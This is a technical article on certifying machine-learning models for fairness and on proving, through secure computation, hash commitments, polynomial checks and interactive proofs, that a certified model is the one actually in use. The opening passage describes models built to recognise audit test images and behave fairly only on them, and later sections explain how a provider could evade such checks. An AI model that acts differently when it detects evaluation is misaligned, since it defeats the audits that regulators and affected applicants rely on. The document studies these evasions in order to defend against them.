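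They also tried to cheat their own test by building two models meant to recognise test images and switch to fair behaviour for them. One compared each input with its nearest known test image. Matching the fair model's gap reduced its accuracy from 91.4% to 81.9%. The other used a detector for unfamiliar inputs, which could barely tell test images from new ones. Both attacks were simple and were tested on the same dataset, and a determined provider would try other attacks. The experiments with altered data also used only images. Rotating a face doesn't change who it shows, but changing the income on a loan application may change the right answer.

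More recently, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a provider that knows the test data in advance can pass a cryptographically sound audit with a model that behaves quite differently on fresh data from the same population. They consider an audit unlikely to be secure if it uses known public datasets or reuses test data that the provider has largely learned. The nine schemes they examined do not include the test with altered images, so their results don't show whether that test is vulnerable.

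Their remedy is to have the provider commit to its model before the auditor draws fresh cases. For an accuracy certificate, they calculate that 10,000 cases are enough if the auditor accepts a measured error rate up to 2 percentage points above the limit. A model whose true error rate is more than 4 points above the limit then passes with a probability below 0.001. With 40,000 cases, the margins shrink to 1 and 2 points.

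### Which fairness definition to sign

A model can pass under one definition of fairness and fail under another. On CelebA, the ordinary model had a smaller gap in error rates than the deliberately biased model but a larger demographic-parity gap (0.083 against 0.039), because the two groups have different mixes of labels. One label applies to about 59% of the images in one group and 48% in the other, so a model that classified every image correctly would have a demographic-parity gap of about 0.11.

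The result can also depend on whether the rule uses a difference or a ratio. A lender that approves 6% of one group and 3% of another has a gap of 0.03, which is within a threshold of 0.05. But the ratio is 0.5, well below the 0.8 that the 80% rule requires.

Equalised odds needs more test people, since the regulator must have enough in every combination of group and true outcome. In the experiments, only CelebA had enough to pass at 0.05. The true outcomes may also be missing. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, points out that outcomes are often recorded only after certain decisions. For example, a lender learns whether someone repays only if it grants the loan, so a regulator testing error rates has no true outcome for people who were refused, unless it guesses. Demographic parity avoids this problem because it uses only the predictions.

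Kilbertus also argues that purely statistical definitions of fairness are fundamentally limited, because two different causal processes can produce identical data but call for different judgements about fairness. A test that counts predictions can't distinguish them, however many people it includes.

### When the population changes

The sample-size rule assumes that future applicants resemble the people in the test sample. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) studies what happens when the share of people with a given outcome changes in one group, but the distribution of model inputs among people with the same outcome and group does not.

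Suppose a model approves 90% of applicants who would repay and 30% of those who would not, in both groups. At first, half of each group would repay. The model approves 60% of each group and makes the wrong decision for 20%, so every gap between the groups is zero. Then a local employer closes, and the share of the second group who would repay falls to 30%. The unchanged model now approves 48% of that group and makes the wrong decision for 24%. The demographic-parity gap has grown to 0.12 and the gap in overall error rates to 0.04, while the equalised-odds gap is still zero.

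Asiaee and Aryan prove that a model that satisfies equalised odds before this kind of change always satisfies it afterwards. They also prove that a useful model can't satisfy demographic parity both before and after the change unless the changes in the two groups offset each other. A regulator that has signed a demographic-parity certificate can still estimate the new gap without waiting for new outcomes, by combining the old error rates with the current applicants' data. If the employer's closure also changes what a reliable borrower looks like, for example by lowering everyone's income, none of these guarantees apply.

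Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, certify a model for a range of similar populations instead of one, because fairness measurements are unstable. When they repeatedly drew 1,000 people from the same dataset and kept the model fixed, the measured gap varied widely. Their certificate bounds the worst gap over all populations within a set distance of the sample, where distance depends on how much people's features would have to change. Any change in a person's group or outcome counts as infinitely far. The certificate therefore covers applicants whose incomes change slightly, but not the employer's closure, which changes the share of people who would repay.

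### Groups too small to test

The smallest group limits how reliable a fairness test can be. If a sample includes only 50 people from a minority group, adding 10,000 people from the majority does not improve the estimate for the minority. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) measures an audit's size by the number of samples from each group for this reason, and also because a model owner might adjust the proportions between groups.

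Testing subgroups makes the shortage worse. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) notes that the number of subgroups grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 subgroups. Under the same settings as before, the rule of Segal and colleagues then requires 7,942 people in each, only 31% more than with 100 groups, but the total rises to 8.1 million. Most of those subgroups won't have 7,942 members. To get groups large enough to test, Segal and colleagues merged every ethnicity except one in CelebA and merged similar dialects in TIMIT. A certificate for merged groups can hide a gap between people within one of them.

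The effect of having too little data on a group depends on what the test sets out to establish. Under the rule of Segal and colleagues, the lender gets no certificate until there is enough evidence that the gap is small, so a tiny group can prevent a fair model from being certified. Other tests look for evidence that a gap exists, and these tend to leave tiny groups unprotected. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) reports that one such test confirmed an artificial gap of 0.15 in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 people and in about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends treating unconfirmed cases as unresolved, not as fair, and reporting group sizes and confidence intervals alongside the result. Where a group is too small for any count to be conclusive, it recommends examining how the decision procedure works and which features it uses, which is hard to do when the test hides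 the model from the regulator.

### Why a larger test doesn't replace the signature

Whether a thorough enough test could make it unnecessary to tie the certificate to one model depends on how much a company could still change the model after the audit. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) calculate this in *Fairness Auditing* for the case where the new model only has to agree with the old one on the people tested.

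If a company's model approves 600 of 1,000 applicants in one group and 540 of 1,000 in another, the gap in approval rates is 0.06. The company can widen the gap by approving the 400 people refused in the first group and refusing the 540 approved in the second, a total of 940 possible changes. Each person in the audit rules out at most one of these changes. If the auditor tests 400 people, chosen as well as possible, 540 changes remain and the gap can grow to 0.60. With 800 people tested, it can still reach 0.20. In experiments with logistic regression and neural networks, companies had less room to widen the gap because these models can't change each answer independently, but they still had some room even with larger audits.

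The regulator's signature on the hash removes this freedom only if someone checks, at each prediction, that the model in use has that hash.

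## Checking inside a secure computation that the certified model is in use

Secure multi-party computation doesn't control what a party enters, so a lender could enter its certified model when the regulator tests it and a different one when an applicant asks for a decision. The computation that produces the decision therefore also has to check that the lender entered the certified model.

### Rehashing the model for each prediction

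Segal and colleagues do this by recomputing the certified hash every time.

1. The lender sends the applicant the regulator's signature.
2. The lender enters its model into a secure computation and the applicant enters her data.
3. The computation runs the model on her data and hashes the weights. She receives the decision and the hash, and the lender receives nothing.
4. She checks the signature against that hash, the test's thresholds and the name of the fairness definition. If it doesn't match, she rejects the decision.

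To pass the check with another model, the lender would have to find one with the same hash or forge the regulator's signature. As in the fairness test, the hash has to come from the same computation as the decision.

The check adds computation because it must hash every weight. Keccak-f, the function at the core of the SHA-3 standard, takes in 1,600 bits and uses 38,400 AND gates, or 24 per bit. A Merkle tree needs about two hashes per block, which brings the total to 48 gates per bit. Segal and colleagues estimate that running the network takes 191 AND gates per bit of the weights, so the check adds about 25%. For a million 32-bit weights, the check adds 1.5 billion gates to the network's 6.1 billion.

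The computation has to read every weight, so it doesn't need a hash tree, which lets a prover open one block on its own. Hashing the model in one pass with SHA3-256 takes about 35 gates per bit, which lowers the overhead to 18%.

These percentages assume that the network uses each weight once, in a general-purpose 32-bit multiplication. Specialised protocols need far fewer gates for the prediction but the same number for the hash. If one needed a tenth as many for the prediction, the Merkle hash would take 2.5 times as many gates as the prediction. Using weights with fewer bits has a similar effect, because the number of gates in a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, while the number in a hash grows only in proportion to it. With 8-bit numbers, multiplying would take about 46 gates per bit of the weights, and hashing would still take 48.

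Segal and colleagues acknowledge that the hash takes a larger share of the running time when inference is faster. Lycklama, Viand and colleagues later measured this effect in *Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024), running the prediction with an efficient three-party protocol. For larger models, checking the weights with SHA-3, or with an older method that commits to each weight separately, took 250 to 6,000 times as long as the prediction. For an image classifier with 3.9 million weights, the SHA-3 check took over thirty hours per prediction on a simulated wide-area network.

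### Changing a single weight

Checking only part of the model would take less work but could miss a small change that matters. In *MPC-Friendly Commitments for Publicly Verifiable Covert Security*, Agrawal, Gascón and colleagues (2021) trained a fairness-constrained model on each of three datasets, then tried altering each weight on its own and kept the change that raised accuracy the most.

| Dataset and task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
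|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, credit risk | 62.7% | 64.3% | 0.359 | 0.122 |
| COMPAS, parole violation | 55.9% | 65.0% | 0.369 | 0.073 |
| Adult, income | 75.8% | 78.8% | 0.261 | 0.111 |

Agrawal and colleagues compare people with the same true outcome and subtract the privileged group's average predicted outcome from the disadvantaged group's. They call a model fair if this gap is at least some threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, for example, changing one weight makes each fair model unfair.

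The fairness-gap rule of Segal and colleagues requires a small difference in either direction. Under that rule the verdict would be reversed, because the original models strongly favour the disadvantaged group and the altered ones treat the groups more equally. The example is therefore weak evidence that one weight can make an even-handed model discriminatory. But it does show that changing one weight can greatly change a model's decisions and that a provider may profit from doing so. Checking a random sample of the weights would probably miss the change.

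### A hash that the applicant chooses

Agrawal and colleagues still check every weight but replace most of the hashing with much simpler operations. An ordinary hash function has to be complicated because the lender knows it in advance and can search for a second model with the same hash. If the applicant picks the function at random and keeps her choice secret, a far simpler function is enough. The researchers call this an *indexed hash function*, where the index is the applicant's choice.

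The simplest useful version, Construction 1, cuts the model into blocks and uses a random mask as long as a block. For each block, it keeps the bits where the mask has a 1 and records their parity, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 otherwise. With the block 1011 and the mask 0110, it keeps the second and third bits, 0 and 1, so the parity is 1. If the lender changes the third bit to 0, the parity becomes 0. A mask of 1100 would miss this change because it leaves out the third bit.

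The parity changes exactly when the mask includes an odd number of the altered bits. This happens for half of all masks because, for any choice of the other mask bits, including or leaving out one particular altered bit switches the count between odd and even.

Construction 1 uses one AND gate per bit, and Construction 2 uses half as many by feeding two neighbouring bits into each gate. If the bits went in unmasked, the pairs 00 and 01 would both give 0, so a lender could swap one for the other with no risk of being caught. The circuit therefore XORs the block with the mask first, which takes no AND gates. The table shows what happens when the lender changes a pair from 00 to 01.

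| Mask for the pair | AND output for 00 | AND output for 01 | Does the change show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | yes |

An AND gate gives 1 for only one of its four possible inputs, so each original pair gives 1 under exactly one mask. Two different pairs give 1 under different masks, so their outputs differ for two of the four masks. Each pair's mask bits are independent of the others, so the parity of the whole block also changes half the time, even if the lender alters several pairs.

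The applicant needs something to compare the result with, so the lender has to commit in advance to the model's hash under every possible mask. With Construction 2 this is impossible. Bringing the cost below one AND gate per bit takes blocks of at least 70 bits, and those have 2⁷⁰ masks. Construction 3 uses a limited list of masks, each of which a pseudorandom generator expands from a short seed. At each prediction, the secure computation does the following:

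1. It expands the applicant's index into a mask of 1,024 bits.
2. It XORs this mask with every 1,024-bit block of the model.
3. It ANDs neighbouring bits in each block and takes the parity of the results, which leaves one bit per block.
4. It hashes those bits with SHA3-256, together with the index and a secret random string that keeps the hash from revealing anything about the model.

A million 32-bit weights make 31,250 blocks, so SHA-3 has to process about 31,250 bits instead of 32 million.

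With a limited list, some changes could by bad luck go unnoticed under more than half of the masks. Agrawal and colleagues prove that no change goes unnoticed under more than a fraction q of them, except with probability 2^−σ, if the number of masks is at least

(σ + b + 1) / (2(q − ½)²)

where b is the block size in bits. They choose σ = 40, b = 1,024 and q = 5/8, which gives 1,065 × 32 = 34,080 masks. Lowering q to 9/16 would quadruple the list. The proof assumes that the lender had no influence over the masks.

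An applicant therefore catches a swapped model with a probability of at least 3/8. If the lender uses a swapped model for ten predictions, the chance that at least one applicant catches it is at least 1 − (5/8)¹⁰, or about 99%.

This holds only if the lender made its list of hashes honestly. Suppose two models have different hashes at 3/8 of the indices. A dishonest lender could fill half of those entries with one model's hashes and half with the other's, so that each model fails the check only 3/16 of the time. Ten swapped predictions would then have about an 87% chance of exposing the lender. To prevent this, the regulator has to confirm during certification that the list belongs to the model it tested.

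The lender signs the list in advance, and during each prediction it signs the index and hash that the applicant receives. If these don't match the list, she has two contradictory signed statements that anyone can verify. She can't frame an honest lender because she can't forge its signature. The lender signs a blinded version of the result, so it can't tell before signing whether the result would expose it.

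### What the check costs

The table below compares the number of AND gates for a model of a million 32-bit weights. The last column uses Segal and colleagues' estimate of 6.1 billion gates for the prediction.

| Check | AND gates per bit | Total for 32 million bits | Added to the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle tree with Keccak-f | 48 | 1.5 billion | 25% |
| SHA3-256 in one pass | 35 | 1.1 billion | 18% |
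| LowMCHash-256 | 14 | 450 million | 7% |
| Construction 3 | 0.54 | 17 million | 0.3% |

LowMCHash-256 is a hash designed for secure computation. Agrawal and colleagues note that the cipher it builds on is relatively new and that researchers have already found attacks on it.

They timed their check on two cloud machines in the same region:

| Model size in bits | Time, Construction 3 | Time, SHA3-256 | Data sent, Construction 3 | Data sent, SHA3-256 |
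|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.07 s | 0.57 s | 2.5 MB | 20 MB |
| 4.2 million | 2.7 s | 133 s | 141 MB | 4.8 GB |
| 67 million | 39 s | 2,200 s (estimate) | 2.2 GB | 77 GB (estimate) |
| 1.07 billion | 591 s | 35,500 s (estimate) | 34 GB | 1.2 TB (estimate) |

The paper's headline figures, 60 times faster with 36 times less communication, come from the last row, where the SHA-3 numbers are extrapolations. The largest comparison run in full gave factors of 50 and 34. For a small credit-scoring model, the advantage is only about eightfold, but either check takes less than a second. These times are for the check alone.

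The lender must also compute its list of hashes, once per model and without any secure computation. In a single process, this took 5 minutes for a model of 4.2 million bits and 5.9 hours for one of 1.07 billion. The hashes are independent, so they can be computed in parallel, and Agrawal and colleagues estimate that 128 threads would cut the longer job to under 3 minutes. The list is at most 1.09 MB. Models of under about a million bits use shorter blocks and need fewer hashes, so the list for a 16,384-bit model is 0.17 MB.

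Agrawal and colleagues also prove that no method of this kind can do much better. XOR gates are linear, so they don't hinder a cheating lender. Suppose a circuit has *a* AND gates and an *m*-bit output, and the lender wants to alter an *n*-bit model without changing any AND gate's inputs or the output. This imposes 2*a* + *m* linear conditions on the alteration. If *n* is larger than 2*a* + *m*, some alteration meets them all, and the lender can find it by solving linear equations. The altered model will pass whichever index the applicant picks.

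An indexed hash with a short output therefore needs at least about half an AND gate per bit, or 16 million gates for 32 million bits. Construction 3 uses 17 million. An ordinary hash function needs at least one gate per bit. Allowing a long output doesn't help much, because an indexed hash that also keeps the model secret still needs a fifth of a gate per bit.

### When the risk of exposure is enough

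A 3/8 chance of exposure each time it cheats is a suitable deterrent for a company that makes many decisions and depends on its reputation. If a lender makes 1,000 decisions a day and uses a more profitable, uncertified model for 1% of them, the chance that nobody catches it on the first day is under 1%. The applicants who catch it can prove it publicly.

The same odds offer little protection when a provider has reason to cheat on a single decision. A provider that wants to deny parole to one prisoner would go undetected up to 5/8 of the time. The risk of being caught also does little to deter a company that is about to close, or an intruder who has replaced the weights on an honest lender's server. A lender also loses little by being caught if no regulator or court penalises it and its customers have nowhere else to go.

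The lender can also stop the computation early. The protocol records the result as inconclusive rather than as cheating, because a lost network connection would look the same. If the lender is also meant to receive the decision, it could enter an uncertified model, read the output and then stop without risk. Agrawal and colleagues suggest withholding the lender's output until the applicant has finished her check. A regulator could also monitor how often each lender's computations fail.

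The computation can catch a swap more reliably by checking several indices at once. Checking ten would catch a swap 99% of the time within a single prediction, using about 5 gates per bit. Lowering the chance of a missed swap to 2⁻⁴⁰ would take 59 indices and about 32 gates per bit, nearly as many as SHA3-256 needs. Agrawal and colleagues also describe an encoding that would keep the count near half a gate per bit for very large models. They have not built it, and they expect no gain from it for a model of a million bits.

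### Checking a polynomial at one point

Arc, a system by Lycklama and colleagues, checks with near-certainty that the certified model is in use, without hashing the weights inside the secure computation. It treats the weights as the coefficients of a polynomial, and the lender publishes a short commitment to that polynomial.

When the lender enters its weights as secret shares, the parties pick a random point and evaluate the polynomial there. This takes only additions and multiplications by public numbers, which need no messages between the parties. They then reveal the value, and the lender proves that the committed polynomial has the same value at that point.

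For example, suppose the lender committed to the weights 3 and 5, which give the polynomial 3z + 5z², with all arithmetic modulo 17. At z = 2 the value is 26, or 9 modulo 17. A lender that entered 3 and 6 instead would get 30, or 13, and fail the check. The two polynomials differ by z², which is zero only at z = 0, so the check would miss the swap at one of the 17 possible points. Arc uses a prime of about 250 bits, so the chance of missing a swap is negligible even with 85 million weights. Because the value at a random point reveals something about the weights, the lender first adds a secret random number to which it has also committed.

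Arc's check took from a few seconds to a few minutes, while the SHA-3 check could take more than a day, but Arc's check was still at least ten times slower than the prediction. Between 35% and 66% of the extra time went on converting the shares from arithmetic modulo 2⁶⁴, which suits the prediction, to the prime field that the commitment requires. This conversion took 25 seconds for the image classifier with 3.9 million weights, in the version that withstands malicious parties. The servers can keep the converted and checked shares for later predictions, so a busy service would need to repeat this work only occasionally. The measurements used three computing parties and a protocol that is secure only if most of them are honest. A lender and an applicant who trust nobody else would need a slower protocol.

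Arc also lets a loan applicant request an audit long after the decision. She keeps a 720-byte receipt that ties together the training data, the model, her application and the result. If she later asks which of her details counted most against her, the lender has to enter the original model into a new secure computation. Checking the input against the receipt reveals any substitution and identifies who made it. Arc can also test whether similar applicants would have received the same decision and find which training examples influenced it.

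### Secure inference for larger networks

Small networks now run quickly under secure computation. In *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026), two servers ran a model that predicts how drugs bind to proteins, with about 9 milliseconds of communication and 1 MB of data sent per prediction, and no loss of accuracy. Sending the data accounts for nearly all of that time, so faster processors would barely reduce it.

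Secure computation is still far from practical for large language models. In *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) reviewed 62 systems published from 2022 to mid-2026 that run transformers, the type of network behind language models, while hiding the input, the weights or both. The largest model run under conventional cryptographic protection had 13 billion parameters, while some commercial models have more than a trillion. For a model with about 70 billion parameters, they project minutes to hours of computing per token.

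Matrix multiplication, which takes most of the time in ordinary inference, is comparatively fast in these systems. The steps between the multiplications, such as the function that turns scores into probabilities, are slower because they need many rounds of messages or long chains of encrypted operations. Published speeds are hard to compare. Das and colleagues found directly comparable results for only one of the 1,891 possible pairs of systems.

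Most of these systems assume semi-honest parties, meaning ones that follow the protocol, so their speeds don't apply to a provider that might swap its model. In *FuseFSS*, Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) made secure inference 1.24 to 1.5 times faster than SIGMA, a leading GPU-based system from 2024. But their security proof covers only semi-honest servers, and their standard setting treats the weights as public. They mention one 2025 system, SHARK, that uses the same kind of cryptography and also withstands malicious parties.

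The largest gains have come from protocols that don't keep the weights secret. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a protocol in which a client sends questions to two servers that may both be malicious, as long as they don't collude. Neither server learns the question, and the client verifies the answer using data that the model's owner publishes with the weights. The protocol is about 11 to 14 times faster than SIGMA, and the servers do no work beyond ordinary inference. A client needs 179 MB of local storage to use Llama 2-70B, compared with 140 GB to run the model locally.

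Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Maverick* that this protocol also needs a trusted party to prepare the verification data, and that this party must not collude with the server. Maverick needs only one server and no trusted party. The server does the matrix multiplications, and the client does the remaining steps and checks the server's results.

Freivalds' method doesn't help with multiplying a matrix by a single vector, because preparing the random check takes as much computation as redoing the multiplication. Maverick therefore encodes the weight matrix in advance with an error-correcting code, which spreads any single wrong number in the server's answer across a large share of the encoded numbers, so the client needs to check only a few of them, chosen at random. Anyone can recompute the encoded matrix from the published weights.

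With this method, a laptop used a version of Llama 4 with 400 billion parameters at 7 to 15 tokens per second, but in that mode the server sees the question. Hiding the question requires an exchange of messages for each multiplication, which is practical only over a very fast connection. The prepared data also takes up much more of the client's storage than in the protocol of Gupta and colleagues.

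Neither approach suits a lender with a secret model, because the data for checking the answers comes from public weights. For an open model, both approaches also confirm which model the server is running, since a server that runs different weights fails the check.

Another approach uses private inference to check the provider. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) proposes two such protocols. One of them, run with SIGMA, was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge proof for a single pass through Llama-2-7B. According to the paper, this protocol is robust to many kinds of attack, but its guarantees are not equal to those of a zero-knowledge proof.

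## Proving a neural network's output with an interactive proof

Much of the overhead of secure computation comes from hiding each party's input from the other. A client who has a model's weights but lacks the hardware to run it on thousands of inputs has an easier problem. She can send the inputs to a server, get the answers back and then check the server's arithmetic by questioning it, an exchange called an interactive proof. SafetyNets, which Ghodsi and colleagues presented in 2017, was to their knowledge the first interactive proof for neural networks.

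Freivalds' method can check a single matrix product, but the verifier needs the whole product, so for a network with several layers the server would have to send the output of every layer. The speech-recognition network that Ghodsi and colleagues tested has three hidden layers of 2,000 neurons. For a batch of 2,048 inputs, the hidden layers' outputs total 12.3 million numbers, or about 200 MB at 16 bytes each. SafetyNets replaces these outputs with an exchange of less than 8 KB.

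### Turning a table of numbers into a polynomial

The client needs a way to check a whole matrix by looking at one number. In a small example with all arithmetic modulo 101, W holds the weights of one layer, and Y holds the outputs of the layer before it, with one column for each input in the batch. If W has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and Y has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), their product Z has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

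Number the rows and columns 0 and 1. The polynomial

Z(a, b) = 19 + 24a + 3b + 4ab

then gives the entry in row a and column b. For example, Z(1, 0) is 43. But the polynomial also has a value at points that aren't in the table, such as a = 3 and b = 5. It is called the multilinear extension of the table, because no variable appears to a higher power than the first. Every table has exactly one. A larger matrix needs one variable for each binary digit of its row and column numbers, so 2,000 rows take 11 variables.

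Changing one entry of the table changes the extension almost everywhere. If the server reports 51 instead of 50, the last term becomes 5ab, and the new polynomial differs from the correct one by ab. The two agree only where a or b is 0, which is 201 of the 10,201 possible points, so they will nearly always differ at a point the client picks at random. In general, by the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, two different polynomials of total degree d agree on at most a fraction d/p of all points.

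### Checking one product

Suppose the server reports Z correctly and the client picks the point (3, 5). She computes Z(3, 5) = 19 + 72 + 15 + 60 = 166, which is 65 modulo 101. She must now check this value without multiplying W by Y.

Thaler (2013), in *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation*, showed how to do this. Each entry of Z is a sum of products of entries of W and Y, and the same formula holds for the extensions:

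Z(3, 5) = W(3, 0)·Y(0, 5) + W(3, 1)·Y(1, 5)

The extensions are W(a, x) = 1 + 2a + x and Y(x, b) = 5 + 2x + b. With a = 3 and b = 5 they become 7 + x and 10 + 2x, so the right-hand side is 7·10 + 8·12 = 166. The client could add these two terms herself, but a real layer has thousands, so she asks the server for the sum and checks it.

1. The server multiplies the two expressions and sends h(x) = 70 + 24x + 2x².
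2. The client checks that h(0) + h(1) equals her claim. It does, because 70 + 96 = 166.
3. She picks a random value for x, say 4, and computes h(4) = 198, which is 97.
4. She computes W(3, 4) = 11 and Y(4, 5) = 18 and checks that their product is also 198.

Suppose the server reports 51 instead of 50. At the point (3, 5) the client now gets 181, which is 80 modulo 101, while the correct value is still 65. The correct h no longer passes step 2, so the server has to send another polynomial. It could send 70 + 54x − 13x², whose values at 0 and 1, 70 and 111, add up to 181. This polynomial agrees with the correct one only at x = 0 and x = 2. When the client picks x = 4, the server's polynomial gives 78, but 11·18 is 97 modulo 101, so she rejects the answer.

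The server can't do better than this, because two different quadratics agree at no more than two points. The client misses the change if her first point happens to hide it (201 chances in 10,201), or if it doesn't but she then picks one of the two bad values of x (2 chances in 101). The total chance is 3.9%. With the prime 2⁶¹ − 1 in place of 101, it is less than 2 in 10¹⁸.

### More rounds

The example needs only one round because the sum has two terms. A layer with 2,000 neurons gives a sum of 2,000 terms. Numbering them in the extension takes 11 binary digits, so the exchange takes 11 rounds. In each round the server adds up the terms over all values of the later digits and sends the result, which is a polynomial in one variable. The client checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the number she is holding, then evaluates it at a random value to get a new number to hold.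 This is the sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992.

The last step, where the client evaluates the original polynomial herself, is essential. MIT's *SumCheck* (2026), a set of lecture notes, shows why with the polynomial x₁ + x₂ modulo 7, whose four values at 0 and 1 add up to 4. The server correctly sends 1 + 2x. The client picks 5 and gets 11, which is 4 modulo 7. The server should now send 5 + x but sends 4x, which passes because its values at 0 and 1 also add up to 4. The client picks 3 and gets 12, which is 5 modulo 7. She detects the error only when she evaluates x₁ + x₂ at (5, 3) and gets 8, which is 1 modulo 7 instead of 5.

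A server that claims a false total has to send at least one wrong polynomial. If the polynomials have degree d, a wrong one agrees with the right one at the client's random value with probability at most d/p. Over m rounds, the soundness error is therefore at most md/p. The number of terms the server has to add halves each round, so the whole exchange takes only a few times as much work as adding them up once.

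### Walking back from the output to the input

In the small example the client could compute Y(4, 5) because she had Y. In a network, Y is the output of a hidden layer that she never sees. She still has the weights, so she can compute W(3, 4) = 11, but the server has to tell her that Y(4, 5) is 18. This gives her a new claim to check, about the previous layer.

A server that lied about the output has to keep lying. After sending 70 + 54x − 13x², it needs 11·Y(4, 5) to equal 78, so it has to claim falsely that Y(4, 5) is 53. It then has to defend that claim in the same way for the previous layer. Eventually it has to make a false claim about the input, which the client can check because she supplied it.

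Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum introduced this backward walk in 2008 for any computation that consists of layers of additions and multiplications. Their protocol, known as GKR, suits neural networks because these already come in layers. In SafetyNets it runs as follows:

1. The client sends a batch of inputs, and the server returns the scores that the last layer computes for each one.
2. The client picks a random point and evaluates the extension of the scores there.
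3. A sum-check over the matrix product reduces this to one value of the weights, which the client computes herself, and one value of the previous layer's outputs.
4. A sum-check over the activation function reduces that value to one value of the previous layer's totals, before activation.
5. The two sum-checks repeat for each layer until only a value of the input remains, which the client computes herself.

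If the server got any output in the batch wrong, the client rejects the whole batch.

Ghodsi and colleagues added step 4 to Thaler's protocol. An activation function is the operation a neuron applies to its weighted total, and SafetyNets uses squaring. Suppose a layer has two neurons with totals 1 and 3, whose squares are 1 and 9. The extension of the totals is 1 + 2x, and the extension of the squares is 1 + 8x. At x = 2, the totals' extension gives 5 and the squares' extension gives 17, not 5² = 25. The client therefore can't check the squares by squaring the value of the totals' extension at her random point.

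But 17 is a weighted sum of the squared totals, −1·1² + 2·3², whose weights, −1 and 2, depend only on her point. She can check this sum with sum-check too. For 2,000 neurons and 2,048 inputs, the sum has about 4 million terms and the check takes 22 rounds. The server sends cubic polynomials this time, because each variable appears once in the weights and twice in the squared total.

### Why ReLU and max pooling don't fit

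Most networks at the time used the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In a finite field, the upper half of the numbers represents negative values, so modulo 101 the numbers 51 to 100 represent −50 to −1. ReLU maps these 50 numbers and 0 to 0, so a polynomial that computes it has 51 zeros and a degree of at least 51. For p = 2⁶¹ − 1, the degree would be at least 10¹⁸, and the server would have to send polynomials of that degree in the sum-check.

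Max pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, fails for the same reason, since the larger of a and b is b plus the ReLU of a − b. SafetyNets sums the values instead. Softmax, which turns a network's scores into probabilities, isn't a polynomial either, but this isn't a problem at the end of the network, because the server can send the scores and the client can apply softmax herself.

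Proof systems that support comparisons usually split a number into its binary digits, as *ZKBoost* (2026) does for decision trees. Later systems for neural networks also use lookup arguments, which check a value against a precomputed table.

### From decimals to whole numbers

Ghodsi and colleagues convert trained weights and inputs to whole numbers by multiplying every weight by one constant and every input by another, then rounding. If both constants are 16, a weight of 0.3 becomes 5 and an input of 0.7 becomes 11. Their product is 55, and dividing by 16·16 gives about 0.215 instead of 0.21.

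Negative numbers work the same way. *Bionetta* (2025), a more recent proof system, gives the example of 0.2 times −0.3 with a scale of 32 and the prime 9,967. Scaling and rounding turns the two numbers into 6 and −10, and −10 is stored as 9,957. The product of 6 and 9,957 modulo 9,967 is 9,907, which stands for −60, and dividing −60 by 32² gives about −0.059.

SafetyNets never divides inside the network, so the scale keeps growing. If inputs and weights both have a scale of s, the first layer's totals have a scale of s². Squaring makes that s⁴, the next set of weights makes it s⁵, squaring makes it s¹⁰, and a third set of weights makes it s¹¹. Doubling s should therefore multiply the largest value in a three-layer network by 2¹¹, or 2,048. Measurements on a network that reads handwritten digits against a noisy background come close to this:

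| Scale of inputs and weights | Error on validation images | Largest value in the network | Fits in the field for p = 2⁶¹ − 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18.8% | 4.0 × 10⁸ | yes |
| 8 | 7.2% | 6.9 × 10¹¹ | yes |
| 16 | 3.6% | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | yes |
| 32 | 3.7% | 2.6 × 10¹⁸ | no |
| 64 | 3.6% | 5.6 × 10²¹ | no |

The limit is half the prime, about 1.15 × 10¹⁸. The paper gives 1.35 × 10¹⁸, but one of its tables rules out a value of 1.3 × 10¹⁸. Ghodsi and colleagues chose a scale of 16 because finer scales brought almost no improvement.

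They also varied the two scales separately. When one was coarse, the error stayed near 19% whatever the other was, but making the other coarse did little harm. The paper labels the sensitive one as the input scale, but doubling it made the largest value grow about 128-fold, or 2⁷. The final scale contains seven factors of the weight scale and four of the input scale, so the labels are probably swapped and the weights, not the inputs, need the precision.

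The growth in scale rules out deep networks. With four layers of weights, the final scale is s²³, which is why the speech network needed a much larger prime, 2¹²⁷ − 1. With ten layers, it would be s¹⁵³⁵, which takes more than 6,000 bits for s = 16, and every multiplication in the network would have to handle numbers of that size.

Later systems avoid this by dividing after each layer. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (2026) describes the usual method. To divide 55 by 16, the prover supplies the quotient 3 and the remainder 7, and the proof checks that 55 = 3·16 + 7 and that the remainder lies between 0 and 15. The second check is a comparison, which SafetyNets cannot perform.

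### Numbers that wrap around

In the small example, 50 is the largest number the field can hold. If the correct score for some class were 51, the client would read it as −50, and the class with the highest score would appear to have the lowest. The proof would still pass, because it covers only the arithmetic in the field, which matches the network's arithmetic as long as every value stays below half the prime in magnitude.

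Ghodsi and colleagues chose their scales by checking the largest value on validation data. This covers ordinary inputs, but an unusual one could produce larger values that wrap around unnoticed. The client could rule this out by bounding the values that any allowed input can produce, but the bound may be far above what occurs in practice and may require a larger prime.

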